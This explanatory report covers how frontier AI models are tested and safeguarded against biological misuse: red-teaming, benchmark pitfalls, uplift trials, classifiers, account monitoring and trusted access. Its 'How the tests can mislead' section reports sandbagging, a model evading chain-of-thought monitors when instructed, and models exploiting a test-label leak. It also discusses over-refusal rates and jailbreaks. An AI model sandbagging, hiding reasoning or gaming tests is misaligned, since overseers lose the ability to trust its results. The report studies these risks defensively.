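Red-teaming usually involves few people and little time. In April 2026, three SecureBio scientists with doctorates and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent a total of about 22 hours talking to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. That is roughly seven hours each, far less than a determined attacker could spend. Governments also take part. Anthropic red-teamed Claude Opus 4.6 with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, in addition to holding its own expert sessions.

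The SecureBio scientists wanted to know how readily GPT-5.5 would discuss dangerous subjects and how extensive its knowledge was. Given a set of samples and a research aim, it proposed experiments that largely matched a real, unpublished follow-up study. But in one case it misread a scientific paper and kept defending the false conclusion until the expert pointed out the error, which a novice might not have noticed.

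The model usually discussed ideas but withheld practical detail, which the scientists thought would limit its value to novices. An experienced person, however, could use the same high-level advice to find the main obstacles in a project and choose the right design tools. A benchmark score could not have supported this distinction between novices and experts. SecureBio concluded that helping experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern. Its specialists later found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful uplift on dual-use tasks, although it still needed human judgement.

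Developers use such findings to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to *Section 2*, the experts who tested Claude Mythos Preview found that it could help a skilled person do more but could not produce novel insights. This distinction matters because Anthropic's higher threshold concerns novel weapons. Red-teaming can also make a benchmark result less alarming. On SecureBio's screening task, a helpful-only version of Astra gave the first answer to earn full marks for both strategy and success, but the experts who reviewed the answer had doubts about its efficiency and reliability and could not tell whether it would work in practice.

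These judgements are hard to reproduce because three other experts might ask different questions. Failing to find dangerous help in 22 hours is also weak evidence that nobody could find it in 200 hours.

### How the tests can mislead

**Saturated questions.** A test is saturated when it no longer separates a strong model from a stronger one. By the formula above, a model whose ability is well beyond a benchmark's difficulty already scores close to 100%, so further progress barely raises its score. Comparisons with people can stop being informative sooner. GPT-5.6 Sol beat every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge benchmarks, so a later model can't improve on that ranking.

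*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks had become uninformative, though some hard ones still distinguished between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real risks, and total scores alone would have hidden these gains. OpenAI is considering dropping two of its four tests for High, including TroubleshootingBench, even though Astra's unadjusted score there was under 50%. A test can run out of useful questions at scores well below 100% if some of the remaining questions are ambiguous or have incorrect reference answers.

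Testers respond by writing harder questions. Some also keep their questions private, which makes it harder for models to learn the answers in training. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists three non-public benchmarks that the organisation developed to cover more areas of biology. New tests can also have faults. In one test, OpenAI asked models to pick which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without telling them that only one would. Some interim versions of the model inferred this from a label in the test's software. A model that knew this could score 20% by guessing, two-thirds of the 30% mark. OpenAI discovered the leak by reading transcripts and retired the test.

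**Weak elicitation** shows up when a score jumps after testers change the set-up but not the model. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI began publishing curves of performance against reasoning effort to make this fault visible. If a curve is still rising at the highest effort, the testers probably haven't found the model's limit.

Removing a model's refusals doesn't always raise its score. On the protein-function test, a helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40, and OpenAI reported the higher number. Some refusals are only partial. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a protein-design task and then completed part of it, so SecureBio's experts had to read the transcripts to see how much the model had helped.

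A model that detects it is being tested might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI looks for signs of this, such as remarks about how the model will be graded, in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This check is becoming less dependable. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being detected.

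Those results come largely from experiments in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. They show that Astra can hide an ability when instructed to, but they are not evidence that it did so on the biology tests. They matter most for interpreting low scores, including the four that kept Astra below Critical. An unexplained drop in scores from one model to the next would be a reason to look more closely, and OpenAI accepts that it needs ways to audit models that don't depend on their written reasoning.

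Tests on a computer leave out the physical laboratory work, however well they are run. SecureBio checked one of its ABC-Bench tasks in a real laboratory, using OpenAI's o4-mini-high model and a standard robot. A human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions, the positions of the materials and webcam photographs, and passed back any error messages. The model wrote the robot's program, and sequencing confirmed that all three attempts assembled the DNA correctly.

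This is good evidence that the robot-programming score reflects a usable skill. It is little guide to how a novice would do working by hand, since the robot did the delicate work and the assistant supplied exactly the information the model needed. SecureBio itself cautions that ABC-Bench covers a narrow part of what an attack would require and does not show that AI has made bioweapons easier to develop. A model's own score also can't show how much a person gains from using it, which has to be measured in trials with people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports one such trial, in which novices with access to language models did better on computer-based biology tasks.

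## Testing people with and without the model

In an uplift trial, researchers give one group a model and internet access, give a similar group only internet access, and compare the results. The approach comes from medicine, where researchers test a drug by comparing patients who take it with patients who don't.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign people to a group with the model or a control group without it. If participants chose their group, the most skilled computer users might all pick the model, and their skill would look like the model's effect. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody measured. The control group can use the internet because a real attacker could too, but researchers have to block chatbots and the AI summaries in search results.

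No trial can ask people to make a biological weapon, so participants work on a harmless task that needs similar skills. Even research that stops well short of a weapon can cause legal problems. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Microsoft researchers designed modified DNA sequences for dangerous pathogens on a computer but did not make any, after being warned that doing so might look like weapons development. A harmless task avoids this problem, but readers then have to judge how much success at it indicates about success at a dangerous one.

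Before the results come in, the team also registers its primary endpoint, the one measure that will answer the main question. If a model has no effect and researchers test 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result by luck. A team that chose its main outcome afterwards could therefore often report an effect that doesn't exist.

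### Written plans and computer tasks

The earliest trials tested planning, which is cheap to study and involves no biological material. In a RAND study published in 2024, 36 people planned attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two language models. Plans made with one model were slightly worse than the internet-only plans and those made with the other were slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI's study, published in January 2024, tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Biologists with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those without it, and students with access scored 0.25 points higher, but these differences weren't statistically significant either. RAND's participants used public models that sometimes refused to help, while OpenAI gave its biologists a research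 version with fewer restrictions.

Anthropic later found larger effects with newer models. According to Zhang and colleagues, novices' gains in the company's acquisition-planning trials contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic has since reported that biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a virus-reconstruction task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. Hindustan Times reported that experts who used the company's Mythos and Opus models worked faster and wrote better protocols, but every protocol still had a critical error that would have made a real experiment fail. A plan can therefore score much higher and still be useless to an attacker. Anthropic chose the tasks and the scoring for these tests of its own products.

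Zhang and colleagues object that earlier trials usually tested one model at a time, some with only eight to ten participants. In their study, 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest, and those in the AI condition could use several leading models from 2025. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 2.63 to 6.87. But 4.16 is a ratio of odds, which compare successes with failures, so 5% accuracy means odds of 5 to 95.

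On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7% and novices without them scored 5.1%, while experts averaged about 22%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The models often scored even higher on their own. On a molecular biology test, they scored 49.2% alone, while novices using them scored 25.3%, so the novices were not making full use of the models.

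This design is weaker than a fully randomised trial. Ten people from non-technical backgrounds answered the short written questions, alternating between having a model and not having one. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the long programming and virology tasks, usually one each. The virology score above comes from the short questions, so it depends on just ten people, however many questions they answered. The gap is so wide, though, that the small sample alone is unlikely to explain it.

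The model's advantage disappeared on a long virology design problem for which the researchers gave both groups the underlying scientific paper. Novices with models scored 53.4%, compared with 58.2% for those without. This suggests that much of a model's value to novices may come from helping them find the right source. The evidence is weak, however, because the researchers accidentally gave participants incomplete instructions.

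Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants with models did not indicate any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This is worrying, but it is a weak test of the safeguards because it relies partly on participants not mentioning difficulty.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The research nonprofit Active Site tested 153 novices in a physical laboratory between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the participants spent eight weeks on tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biology-related fields, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

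The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before learning which group they were in. They then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions. They had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

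To meet the primary endpoint, a participant had to complete three core tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. A warm-up task tested pipetting, and an extension task involved measuring RNA. The table shows success rates from Hong and colleagues and from the team's own summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

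| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |

Four people with models completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without them. The benefit was clearest in cell culture, where people with models succeeded about six days earlier on average. The difference in success rates for that task was not quite statistically significant among all 153 participants (P = 0.059), but it was significant among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions (P = 0.025). This finding is fragile because the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit, and did not correct for testing several tasks.

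Participants with models also tended to get further through tasks they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided the work after pipetting into 22 steps, and the share of participants who completed each step was higher in the group with models for all but the last step in DNA assembly. However, these results are not independent, because a group in which more people start a task will tend to stay ahead at later steps.

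The team then combined the results from all five tasks in an analysis it had not planned in advance. It estimated that access to models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. If the assumptions of the analysis are right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). The results suggest a modest benefit, but they are also compatible with no effect or a somewhat lower chance of success. A threefold improvement is unlikely.

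### Why the trial could miss a real benefit

The result on the primary endpoint is too imprecise to show whether AI helps novices. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have been ahead. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of finishing by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

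Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Roughly, the number of participants a trial needs in each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected success rates, z₁ depends on the risk of a false alarm that the researchers accept, and z₂ depends on the risk they accept of missing a real effect. For the planned rates and a 90% chance of detecting the difference, the formula gives about 72 people per group, close to the 75 that the team aimed for. But if 6.6% of novices could finish with the internet alone and a model doubled that to 13.2%, the trial would need about 250 people per group to have even an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

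Statisticians call this chance of detection a trial's power. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about 36% power if models doubled the odds of finishing, and 73% if models tripled them. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect on completion, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

Completions were rare partly because the endpoint required success at three tasks. This is realistic, since failure at any of them would stop someone from making a virus, but it also means that small gains on each task can compound. If people had a 40% chance of success at each of three independent tasks, 6.4% of them would complete all three. If a model raised each chance by ten percentage points, to 50%, 12.5% would do so, nearly twice as many. A trial of this size would probably miss such a gain.

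The trial still gave researchers a baseline for what novices can do. This had been a major point of disagreement, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and had a researcher on the trial. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of novices would finish without models and 27% with them, so they overestimated both groups.

### Why novices gained less in the laboratory

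The novices in both studies used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so differences between the models don't explain why the gains were so much larger on computer-based tasks. Part of the difference comes from how well novices did without a model. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, so even if everyone with a model had succeeded, their success rate would have been at most 1.8 times as high. Novices who get only 5% of difficult questions right have room for a much larger relative improvement.

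Laboratory work also demands more from the user than a benchmark, where an expert has already written a precise question and a correct answer completes the task. A novice in a laboratory has to notice a problem, describe it, judge the model's advice and then carry it out. People are often poor at judging the advice. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% confident. A wrong answer can waste days of laboratory work, whereas on a benchmark it affects only one question.

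Some skills are also easier to learn by watching someone. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants with models could upload photographs of their work, but 40% never uploaded an image. People who used the models more did not do better at cell culture. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without models became more convinced that AI would have helped.

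People with models failed partly because they lacked hands-on skill, but many had also chosen the wrong materials. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined their chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Before assembling DNA, participants had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis recorded 56 people with models as requesting the right materials, of whom only 12 completed the task, implying a 21% success rate at the practical stage. But the notebooks showed that many had requested extra materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41%.

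The models had often given these participants incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes and handled poorly written prompts better. Newer models might therefore help novices more, even if their practical skills stayed the same. In the trial, 60 people with models requested materials. If all of them had chosen correctly and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is optimistic, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, and it covers only one of the three core tasks.

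Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that inexperience offers little protection because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The cell culture results lend this argument some support because 55% of novices with only the internet succeeded at a task that depends on sterile technique and judging cell health by eye. The low completion rate for the full sequence is evidence against it.

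The trial could also overstate or understate what a real attacker would achieve. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and chose a virus that is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. An attacker would have to obtain their own and might face a harder biological task. But a determined person could also spend much more than 156 hours and become far better at using AI.

### Laboratory evidence on newer models

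The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation supported Active Site's multi-participant laboratory trial. The Forum represents the companies whose models were tested, and staff from several developers helped design and run the study. Hong and colleagues state that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Advance registration and blind grading also made it harder for anyone to influence the result.

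Hindustan Times reported that Active Site planned to run a follow-up trial later in 2026. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift studies with more advanced models as future work. The main laboratory evidence therefore concerns mid-2025 models, while trials of newer models, such as Anthropic's with Mythos, test written plans and protocols.

*An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs*, published by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in July 2026, makes a more alarming claim about that year's models. Its main finding is that users can induce leading models to produce hazardous biological designs that also work in the physical world. However, the evidence for this is a case study of three models with simulated novice and expert users. The case study had no internet-only group, so it can't measure uplift. The laboratory also built the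 AI system that attacked the models' safeguards and evaluated the results.

The paper also contradicts itself about the laboratory work. According to its abstract, the team physically produced selected designs, but according to its introduction, the team did no physical synthesis, for biosafety reasons. Even if the abstract is right, the method only tests whether a design yields the intended protein, which falls far short of showing that it would produce a working virus. Another laboratory would need to check the claim before readers could give it much weight.

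### Trials take longer than model releases

METR estimates that Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took the full attention of four people for more than a year. Developers typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and a planned release. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and its results appeared about eight months after participants started work. Jasper Götting, head of AI research at SecureBio, said in The Irish Times that a jump in hacking ability is easy to detect, whereas detecting one in biology would typically take "costly and slow wet-lab experiments".

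METR considers money a smaller obstacle than finding people who can run such a trial. It estimates that LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million to create, more than the trial, although developers can reuse a benchmark on each new model. It proposes laboratory trials about every six months, each covering several models, to check whether the benchmark scores that developers collect in between still indicate what people can do with a model. Giving existing participants another model costs little. But if everyone can use every model, researchers can't tell which one helped, and separate groups for each model would require many more participants.

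A six-month gap is also acceptable only if the developer can respond to a bad result. A company that runs a model on its own servers can strengthen the safeguards later, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. METR accepts this limit and adds that the gap must be short enough to keep the risk in the meantime tolerable.

Trials with experts will be harder to run, because experts are more difficult to recruit than students and success is less clearly defined in original research than in an established procedure. They would also need closer oversight, because skilled participants could discover something dangerous. Yet the highest thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic concern help for experts. Joe Torres, who led Active Site's trial, told Hindustan Times that the field still lacks good data on whether AI helps experienced biologists or skilled AI users most.

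METR advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them. Recent classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that waited for a worrying result would have to delay its next model or release it with barely tested protections.

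## Choosing and layering the safeguards

Once a developer decides that a model needs safeguards, it can add them at many points, from filtering the training data to verifying customers' identities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) groups the options by what they do. Developers can limit what a model knows, train it to decline dangerous requests, detect and stop misuse as it happens, or control who gets access. They can also support defences outside AI, such as the screening of DNA orders. Only refusal training and automated monitoring of prompts and answers appear in every member company's safety framework. The taxonomy does not cover protecting the model from theft, although someone who stole the model could run it without the safeguards on the company's servers.

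### Removing hazardous training data

The most direct safeguard is to remove dangerous material from the training data, since a jailbreak can't extract information that was never in the model. Developers find this material with keyword filters or classifiers that recognise content such as weaponisation procedures. The main drawback is that filtering makes the model less useful for science, because so much biological knowledge is dual-use. Filtering can also fail if the missing facts can be inferred from the harmless material that remains.

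Biological design tools provide some of the clearest evidence on how well excluding training data works. The developers of ESM3, which generates proteins, left viral proteins out of its training data. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Both models performed poorly on virus-related tasks as a result, according to Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. But some of the same researchers then fine-tuned Evo 2, training it further on a smaller dataset of sequences from viruses that infect humans. It became better at predicting human-infecting viruses it had not seen. Someone who has the missing data can therefore restore at least part of the ability, though the experiment does not show that fine-tuning works as well as training on all the data from the start.

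Language models learn about biology mostly from text, so these results may not carry over to them. Anthropic researchers tested filtering on language models in 2025 and found that it reduced the models' performance on hazardous questions but largely preserved their performance on harmless biology.

If the data can restore the ability, controlling the data matters as much as filtering it. In February 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels, which sort pathogen data by how much it could help an AI system learn dangerous abilities. Despite the similar name, they are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels.

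| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None, or optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a log of who used the data |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Accredited identity |
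| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses that infect people, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the proposed use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known forms | Pre-screening |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that had passed a safety check could leave. If they trained a model there on the most hazardous data, they could not take its weights away. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, and scientists would be guaranteed a decision by a set deadline and could appeal it. The restrictions would not apply to data on pathogens causing a major ongoing outbreak, because sharing it quickly can save lives.

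The proposal covers only newly created data, so data that is already public would stay public. It also assumes that the most dangerous abilities depend on functional data, meaning laboratory measurements of what a virus or its proteins do. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If such models keep improving, controls on functional data will be less effective, and the levels would need to be redrawn. The levels are therefore best treated as hypotheses to test, as their creators describe them.

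Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training. This method, called unlearning, is cheaper than training a new model, but modest fine-tuning or careful prompting can sometimes bring the knowledge back. Developers could instead teach the model plausible but false instructions for dangerous procedures, which is also experimental. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this could make the model less reliable in general and mislead legitimate researchers.

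### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training changes how the model responds but leaves its dangerous knowledge in place. Developers show the model dangerous requests paired with suitable refusals, then reinforce the answers that human or AI judges prefer. Some also train it on jailbreaks so that it learns to resist them. Refusals need no separate system when the model runs, which keeps running costs low, but a new jailbreak may still get around them, and fine-tuning can undo them.

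A stricter model tends to refuse more harmless questions. OpenAI tests refusals on a mixture of synthetic prompts, red-teaming and real use. Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for handling severe biological requests safely, compared with 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.970 on dual-use requests, compared with 0.911 for Sol. But Astra scored lower than Sol for avoiding refusals of harmless requests, at 0.978 compared with 0.989. If these scores are the share of requests handled correctly, Astra refused harmless requests about twice as often as Sol.

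OpenAI has also trained Astra to switch to a more cautious setting, in which it declines a wider range of dual-use biology requests. The company can turn the setting on in high-risk situations, so it doesn't have to impose the strictest rules on everyone.

### Classifiers and the base-rate problem

Classifiers can block a harmful answer even when a user has persuaded the model to give one. OpenAI checks conversations with Astra in two steps. A fast classifier picks out those that touch on hazardous subjects and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which compares each response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. This monitor also blocks some laboratory help that the model's refusal training would allow. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's activations, the internal signals it produces as it writes. If these signals suggest that a harmful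 answer is coming, the system pauses the text while a separate check decides whether to block it.

Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that these classifiers determine which Fable 5 requests go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. If they flag a harmless request by mistake, the user gets a weaker answer instead of none.

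Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers account for around 5% of the total cost of running its models, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. A larger problem than cost is that malicious users are rare, so even an accurate classifier flags mostly innocent people.

An invented example shows the scale. Suppose people hold a million conversations about biology with a model each day, and ten of them are malicious. A classifier catches 95% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

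malicious conversations flagged = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

innocent conversations flagged = 999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

share of flags that are malicious = 9.5 / (9.5 + 5,000) ≈ 0.19%

Only about one flag in 530 is a real threat. If a human reviewer spent five minutes on each flag, the company would need about 52 people working eight-hour days to find nine or ten malicious conversations. The reviewers would also be tired and used to false alarms, so they might miss some real threats. For half the flags to be real threats, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one innocent conversation in 100,000.

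A second check can greatly reduce the number of conversations that people must review. Suppose a slower model reviews the 5,010 flagged conversations, keeps 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly keeps 2% of the innocent ones. That leaves about 100 innocent conversations and between eight and nine malicious ones, which one person could review in about nine hours. However, the system now catches 85.5% of malicious conversations instead of 95%. The calculation also assumes that the second model can clear innocent conversations that the first wrongly flagged. If both models respond to the same alarming words, the second will clear far fewer.

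The 0.5% average is misleading for scientists because false alarms are not spread evenly. Suppose researchers who study pathogens, the people with the best reason to ask about dangerous biology, account for 20,000 of the million conversations and 4,000 of the 5,000 false flags. The system then interrupts one in five of their conversations, but only about one in 1,000 of everyone else's.

Anthropic accepted this drawback when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. The company argued that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including many users who never ask about biology. The rerouting soon caused a backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Anthropic then rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and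 retrained the classifier. In August 2026 it reported that the update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing.

In the invented example, an 85% cut would reduce the 5,000 false flags to 750. Whether the system is better overall depends on how many malicious conversations it now misses. Anthropic wrote that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use requests, but its announcement gave no detection rate. The update mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use Fable 5 for their work.

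### Watching accounts over time

In its plans for the High threshold, OpenAI worries less about one bad answer getting through because a novice trying to make a weapon would probably need repeated troubleshooting, tailored to their own problems. If an attacker needed ten conversations and a mediocre classifier independently had an even chance of flagging each one, the chance of escaping notice every time would be about one in 1,000. In practice, the chance would probably be higher, because a disguise that works once is likely to work again.

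Companies therefore look for patterns across an account. When an account passes a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it automatically or by hand. It can then add monitoring, block more kinds of answer, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or ban the account. A business that builds a product on OpenAI's models can send OpenAI an identifier for each customer, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business. Kaplan told TIME in 2025 that Anthropic removes users who persistently try to jailbreak Claude.

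Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a case in which this kind of monitoring mattered. The researchers had concealed their location and the purpose of their work. Single requests in biology can look legitimate, but Anthropic blocked the researchers because of the overall pattern. The story depends on Anthropic's interpretation of that pattern, and an honest researcher in a sensitive field could produce a similar pattern.

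Account monitoring also reduces users' privacy. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. It is developing a system that would run the same checks on data stored in a customer's own infrastructure.

The Frontier Model Forum points out that blocking misuse may also make it harder to detect, because malicious users who are refused outright know to try something else. One experimental alternative is to slow the model down or quietly give worse answers on a dangerous topic. That might waste an attacker's time, but after a false alarm it could give a scientist bad advice with no warning.

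### Trusted access for biologists

Access controls depend on who the user is. Some are crude, such as blocking users in sanctioned countries, who can evade the block by disguising their location. Identity checks discourage misuse because they link users' real names to their requests, but they fail against stolen identities and exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

Trusted access uses the same checks to let legitimate scientists do more with a model. In the invented example, pathogen researchers accounted for 2% of the conversations but 80% of the false flags. If a company vetted them and moved them to a version with looser filters, false flags would fall to about 1,000 a day, and the company could filter everyone else more strictly.

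OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research programme is for organisations. OpenAI examines the institution and its intended use, then allows some higher-risk, dual-use answers. It continues to monitor these users and still blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. Anthropic goes further in separating general users from vetted ones by releasing the same model under two names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Fable as the version for general use, with additional safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has fewer restrictions and is available only to vetted organisations. Life scientists can apply through the company's Life Sciences Verification Program, which also offers Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

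Vetting can fail if an approved person turns malicious or someone steals their login. When Anthropic began exempting some users from its classifiers in 2025, it checked their information security as well as the legitimacy of their organisation. It also paid outside firms to search public forums and black markets for leaked credentials.

An approved user could also cause harm by accident. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, proposes requiring a biosafety certification or a similar assurance for access to any model with sufficiently dangerous biological abilities. GovAI expects AI to bring more people into advanced biology, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that mean no harm but lack safety training. Certification would reduce accidents among them and make unsafe or unauthorised work easier to notice.

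This would give developers something more concrete to check than a stated research purpose. But a certificate shows that a laboratory handles materials safely, and is weak evidence of what its staff intend. A state weapons programme might have excellent containment. The requirement could also shut out careful small laboratories that lack the resources for the paperwork, and a computational biologist who never touches a pathogen may have no laboratory to certify. GovAI presents biosafety as a foundation for other defences and does not claim that it could replace measures aimed at deliberate misuse.

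Similar proposals exist for biological design tools, which often come from universities with no staff to vet users. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, by Carter, describes how developers of these tools could manage access to them. Its publisher, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants to limit the most powerful tools to responsible researchers and make their safeguards hard to remove.

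### Layers that fail for different reasons

Each of these safeguards is imperfect, so developers use several together. How much this helps depends on whether they fail at the same time. Suppose three layers each stop 90% of dangerous requests. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

If 5% of dangerous requests use a disguise that defeats every layer, at least 5% will get through, which is 50 times the 0.1% expected if the layers failed independently. Each layer would still stop 90% of dangerous requests when tested alone, so a developer that tests its safeguards only one at a time would not see the difference.

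OpenAI tries to avoid giving its safeguards the same weaknesses by training Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers and account-level detection. This should help when a gap in one set of training data causes a failure. It helps less when a user makes a dangerous project look like vaccine research, because the model and the classifiers both rely on the same innocent-looking text. Identity checks and DNA screening use different information, so they are more likely to catch what the model and classifiers miss.

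Extra layers also add false alarms. If three layers each wrongly stop 1% of harmless requests, and do so independently, together they stop almost 3%. Trusted access reduces the number of scientists affected, and Anthropic's fallback model reduces the harm that each false alarm does.

OpenAI and Anthropic now combine the layers in similar ways, with refusals and classifiers for everyone, enforcement against suspicious accounts, and looser rules for vetted biologists. The main difference is that OpenAI stops the answer to a blocked request, while Anthropic's general-use model usually passes the question to a weaker model. Google, DeepMind's parent company, belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, so its framework includes refusal training and automated monitoring, but these commitments are too broad to show whether Gemini's protections are stronger or weaker than its rivals'.

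### Protecting the weights, and publishing them

These safeguards depend on the developer controlling the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run it on their own machines, without the company's classifiers or account checks. To prevent theft, OpenAI restricts access to the weights, monitors for attempts to copy them, limits what can leave its networks and encrypts saved versions of Astra. OpenAI strengthened these controls largely because of the model's hacking abilities, but they protect equally against theft for biological misuse.

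A developer that publishes its model's weights deliberately gives up this control. Open models benefit scientists, who can study them, adapt them and use them on confidential data, but few of the safeguards remain once the weights are public.

| Safeguard | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Removing training data | Remains, but fine-tuning on the missing data can restore some ability |
| Refusal training | Remains at first, but users can remove it by fine-tuning |
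| Classifiers | Users can choose not to run them |
| Account monitoring and bans | No longer possible, because users need no account |
| Trusted access | No longer possible, because anyone can download the model |
| Screening of DNA orders | Unaffected |

Data removal is therefore the most promising technical safeguard for open models. Researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that develops open models, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that filtering training data made language models substantially more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. The Evo 2 result is consistent with this, because the researchers who fine-tuned Evo 2 had the kind of data that its developers had left out. How long filtering remains effective probably depends on how easily an attacker can get that data, and on their skill and computing power. Bloomfield and colleagues use this to argue for their data levels, since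 publishing a filtered model would be less worrying if the most dangerous data were hard to obtain.

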